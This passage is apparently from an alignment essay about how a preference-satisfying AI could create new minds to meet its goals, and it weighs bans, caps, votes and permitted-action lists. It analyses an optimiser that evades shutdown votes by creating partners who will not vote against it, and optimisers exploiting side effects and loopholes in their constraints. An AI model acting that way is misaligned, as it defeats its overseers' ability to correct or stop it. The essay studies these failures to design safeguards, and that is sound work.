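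The method has the same weakness here as with the recommender, where some drift remained. Farquhar and colleagues say that removing an incentive is safe only if the delicate part of the world is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it rarely do harm. Birth rates and family life respond to housing, work and medicine, so an optimiser could greatly change the next generation without aiming to. And if a company began selling made-to-order companions, the optimiser could use them, much as the AI takes the short route once the person is in the river.

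The designer must also specify what would have happened by default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating the world under a trusted policy, using a rule for how things usually develop, or assuming that nothing changes. If the default is a population that never changes, the optimiser has no reason to build schools for children who will be born anyway. A simulation avoids this problem but has to predict decades of births that nobody can observe. Beyond a single step, experiments cannot measure the required effects without further assumptions.

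Later work limits how far ahead a system has reason to plan. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method that combines a reward for the current step with an overseer's approval of the action. It proves that this method gives a system an incentive to control its current situation and rewards but not later ones, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives it an incentive to control all later ones too. Such a system would gain nothing from the contentment of people born in fifty years. It might still create a companion who pleases someone at once, and if its overseer approved of engineering successors, that approval would reward it for doing so.

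### Protecting people who do not exist yet

The ban on altering existing people protects a group that will eventually die out, so a designer might extend it to everyone who will ever exist. But nobody can be created without values, and a future person has no earlier mind to leave unaltered.

The extended ban therefore has two readings. If tampering means changing a mind that already exists, the optimiser can still design any new minds, provided it doesn't alter them afterwards. If giving someone their first wants also counts as tampering, the optimiser can't create anybody, and it may have to refuse to help a couple conceive.

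Bales worried that training an AI might alter someone who already exists. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) points out that nobody can create such systems without training them, so training does not straightforwardly alter an existing person. It also considers an analogy with educating children. A designer who accepts that analogy would want some protection to begin before training ends.

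A compromise would require the optimiser to draw each newcomer's temperament at random from the range found among humans. It could then no longer build beings to suit a particular man or to be content with very little. If the newcomers' average satisfaction were also 0.6, adding them would raise the total but not the average. However, this rule is a constraint on outcomes, because it specifies what future people may be like and no longer protects anyone's existing wants.

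Extending protection can also give created beings power over everyone else. A commenter on Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), an essay about how to treat agents with different values, worried that someone could mass-produce the simplest entity whose boundaries others must respect. If a trillion such beings have a right not to be disturbed, their creator gains control of wherever they live.

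### Deciding what counts as a mind

A ban on creating new minds avoids the question of which values to give them. It stops the optimiser from creating sentient companions or adding contented beings to raise the number of satisfied minds. To obey the ban, the optimiser needs a test for whether something has a mind. A ban on altering existing people mostly doesn't require such a test, because a designer can identify the protected people by pointing to them.

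In *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed a test, called a *nonperson predicate*, that returns 1 for every person and either 0 or 1 for anything else. A result of 0 therefore guarantees that something is not a person, but a result of 1 does not show that it is one. Designers could use several such tests, each suited to different systems, and allow anything that received a 0 from at least one of them. But Yudkowsky admitted that he had no such tests, "at least, no nontrivial ones." A test that always returned 1 would satisfy the definition, but it would prevent the optimiser from building anything.

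He wanted the test because an AI might create people without meaning to. To predict someone accurately, it might build a model so detailed that the model was itself a person, and it might test and discard trillions of these models. An optimiser searching for a companion could do the same, because it has to predict how each candidate would behave with her partner. It may create and destroy a great many people during the search, even if it never gives any of them a body. A simulation of how humanity would have developed without the AI carries the same risk.

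One reader asked why a friendly AI could not work out the answer itself. Yudkowsky replied that it would have to understand consciousness without simulating anything conscious to avoid creating people in the process. Another comment under the essay pointed out that the boundary between people and other things is fairly sharp today partly because few intermediate cases exist. An optimiser could create more of them. For example, if the ban covers anything with feelings, the best companion it allows may be one that falls just short of having them.

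Philosophers also disagree about which minds matter morally. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) discusses views on which a conscious being matters only if it can also have good or bad experiences, or experiences that motivate it. The paper expresses doubt about that requirement. It also describes a trade-off in designing advanced AI, in which systems more like human minds are more likely to be beings that alignment can wrong, while less humanlike ones pose a greater risk of what it calls alien harms. A ban on creating minds that matter morally would push an optimiser towards less humanlike systems.

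Such a ban also permits mindless companions, which Yudkowsky thought worse for humanity than sentient ones. A designer who shares his concern would need a separate rule against them.

### Ordinary births and accidental ones

A ban on new minds, taken literally as a limit on outcomes, would forbid human births. An optimiser could comply by making everyone infertile, so the designer would have to exempt ordinary births. The optimiser could still shape the next generation by advising parents, and the designer would also have to decide whether fertility treatment, embryo screening and matchmaking count as ordinary.

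Limiting the ban to minds that the optimiser itself creates would solve some of these problems, but "creates" is hard to define. Even a new railway timetable changes whom people meet and when they conceive, so within a few generations nearly everyone alive may owe their existence to it. If causing someone to exist counts as creating them, the ban rules out almost everything an optimiser could do on a large scale.

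If a constraint exempts side effects, the optimiser can use them. Arbital's *Low impact*, an article on limiting how much an AI changes the world, gives the example of the weather. If almost any action will eventually rearrange the atmosphere, a system may as well choose the arrangement it prefers. Similarly, an optimiser with several equally good timetables could choose the one likely to produce the most easily satisfied children. A designer might forbid it to choose on that basis, but would then restrict the optimiser's reasons as well as the outcome, as Farquhar and colleagues do.

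In the discussion of Carlsmith's essay, Steven Byrnes expected that people would eventually be able to create sentient minds on their home computers. An optimiser would have reason to monitor every computer if its rule were that no such minds may exist, but not if the rule were only that it must not make them itself.

There is still a good case for a temporary ban. Wei Dai, another commenter, argued for keeping humanity's options open until people understand morality better, because they can hand over power or resources later. The same reasoning applies to creating minds, since people can create them later but cannot fairly undo their creation. Carlsmith replied that this kind of argument might also justify programmers in empowering only their own values at first and deciding later whether to include the rest of humanity. Anyone defending a temporary ban therefore needs to say who will decide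 when it ends.

### Caps and matched populations

A cap on the number of beings is much easier to check than a ban on creating minds, though the optimiser still needs a rule for what to count. A cap also stops the optimiser from creating beings endlessly to bring an average ever closer to 1.0. But the optimiser can still make companions if the cap leaves room for them, so a cap of twenty would allow one companion for each of ten people.

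The cap also makes places scarce. Suppose the ten people are at 0.6 and the optimiser fills the other ten places with newcomers at 1.0, who do nothing for the original ten. The average is then 0.8, and the optimiser can't add anybody else to reach its target of 0.9. If an original person dies and another newcomer at 1.0 takes the place, the average rises by 0.02, so five such replacements would reach the target. Because the original people keep the average below the target, the designer would need to forbid the optimiser from hastening their deaths or discouraging them from having children.

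A stricter rule would require the population to match the one that would have existed without the AI. Nobody could apply this to individuals, because almost any large action changes who is conceived. Matching population statistics is more practical but can have terrible results. In Arbital's example, an AI cures cancer while trying to change the world as little as possible, then takes other action to keep the annual number of deaths constant. Likewise, if the AI had to match population size, saving a thousand people would put the population a thousand above the target.

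The designer could match the newcomers' traits instead and let their numbers vary. The rule might require each generation to be as hard to satisfy, on average, as demographers would have expected without the AI. This would block the gradual shift towards contented children even if every parent chose freely. But it would also prevent parents from sparing their children a hereditary disease that causes misery, unless the designer allowed an exception. An optimiser could also get around the rule by adjusting some trait that nobody had thought to measure.

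Any such rule treats the world without the AI as an acceptable standard. *Constructive Alignment* warns that a baseline without intervention is inadequate where people are already on course for addiction, discrimination or violence. The baseline also becomes harder to estimate every year, and after a century with the AI, nobody could say with much confidence what people would have been like without it.

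### Asking for approval

A designer can let people judge the optimiser's plans instead of specifying an acceptable outcome in advance. The 90% shutdown rule in Yudkowsky's story does this, but it takes effect only after the damage is done. A requirement to get approval first would almost certainly have kept Stephen and Helen together, provided that the AI described the plan honestly.

The story's rule counts only humans. If the created partners also had a vote and there was one for every human, unanimous human opposition would be only 50% of the vote. If the newcomers never ask the AI to die, it is safe once they number more than one-ninth of the human population. The woman in the cell might have voted with the humans, since she says she would never have done this to anyone. An optimiser with survival as a goal would have reason to create less sympathetic partners.

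Excluding new beings from the vote would prevent this, but it may be unfair to them. The woman considers them persons, and they will have to live in the world the voters choose. *Positive Alignment* (2026) suggests that judgements about well-being may expand to include the agency and welfare of artificial minds. Permanently excluding new beings would leave a growing share of the population without a vote. But they cannot vote before they exist, and if the optimiser predicted their votes from its own designs, it could design beings that would vote yes.

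In the discussion of Carlsmith's essay, Tamsin Leake proposed weighing each being's values by the influence it would have had if events had gone more fairly, instead of the influence it has. In a vote, this could give created beings a say without rewarding whoever mass-produced them. The original people might keep a fixed share of the votes on whether to create more beings, while everyone voted on other matters. Somebody would still have to decide what was fair, and that decision would matter more as the original people died.

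Approval also becomes less informative if the AI has influenced the voters. Tomašev and colleagues describe a *trust trap*, in which a person keeps relying on an assistant because the two agree so closely, although their shared views no longer match the world. Such a person might approve whatever the assistant proposed. A vote is also the wrong way to settle private matters. It would be absurd to require 90% of humanity to approve each couple's fertility treatment, but if couples decide for themselves, nobody votes on the combined effect of their choices.

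### Lists of permitted actions

A designer can also reverse the default, as Yudkowsky suggested, and allow only kinds of action that people have approved in advance. A housing system might then be allowed to build and repair homes. It would need no test for minds, because creating anything that might have one would not be on the approved list.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to write these lists. It argues that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. It envisions many systems with different standards instead of one powerful system that serves the combined preferences of humanity. An AI doctor would then have the duties of a good doctor, which don't include raising the world's average happiness. If no system has that goal, none has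 a reason to create satisfied minds to meet it.

This approach works well against companions and counted members, because no existing role involves making people from nothing. It is much weaker against successors. Fertility doctors, teachers and matchmakers already influence who is born and what they grow up to want, so an AI in one of these roles could shape later generations using only permitted actions. Dividing the work among many systems would help if their influences differed, but not if they all ran on the same model and favoured the same traits.

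Permitted categories also need clear limits. An AI allowed to "improve housing" might design homes that discourage large families. In the discussion of *Low impact*, one participant doubted that anyone could teach an AI the category of everything it should avoid, and wished for a simple concept that would hold up under strong optimisation and still allow important and useful actions. A list of permitted actions removes the need to teach that category, but whoever writes the list still has to find categories that an optimiser cannot stretch to cover unintended actions.

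A permitted-action system might discover that changing school hours would relieve thousands of depressed teenagers, and then have to wait for someone to approve the change. For most proposals this delay would be acceptable, particularly if the system could explain its discovery. The delay would do much more harm in an emergency that nobody had foreseen.

### In defence of constraints on persons

None of this shows that the editing ban is a bad rule. It forbids the AI to alter people's minds, and in the story the AI obeys. Stephen can still object to what has happened because his love for Helen is intact. A worse AI might have removed that love and left him happy with the arrangement. A law against assault has a similar purpose, and people don't consider it a failure just because a country where everyone obeys it can still be a miserable place to live.

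Constraints on persons are also easier to agree on. People who disagree about whether adding happy lives improves the world can all accept that an AI should not alter them without permission. A constraint on outcomes requires its designer to decide how many people there should be or what they should be like. If the designer gets this wrong, a powerful AI may impose the mistake on everyone, including people not yet born.

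Another advantage of constraints on persons is that they need not give an AI a reason to control anyone else. An AI that must not edit minds can comply by leaving them alone, whereas one responsible for keeping new minds out of the world has to stop other people from making them. A constraint on persons loses this advantage if the designer turns it into a goal. The commenter who worried about mass-produced entities also warned that an AI that maximised respect for boundaries would encourage people to describe whatever they wanted as a boundary violation.

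The same commenter thought that rules based on boundaries suffered badly from the nearest unblocked strategy problem. That is true if the rules are people's only protection against an optimiser with a bad goal. But Byrnes argued that an AI could be capable enough to invent technology while also caring about following norms and respecting boundaries for their own sake, as many humans do. Such an AI would care about the ban on tampering, among other things, and would not be looking for a way around it. Byrnes also warned that systems concerned only with the distant future might outcompete this kind of AI, since they could break the norms whenever they could get away with it.

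The defence therefore depends on what else guides the AI. If it already gives weight to people's marriages, families and plans, a ban on altering minds gives them extra protection in case it misjudges what is good for them. The fool's AI valued Stephen's marriage only as a source of happiness. A ban on altering his mind could not have changed that, and neither could a longer list of things it must not do to him.
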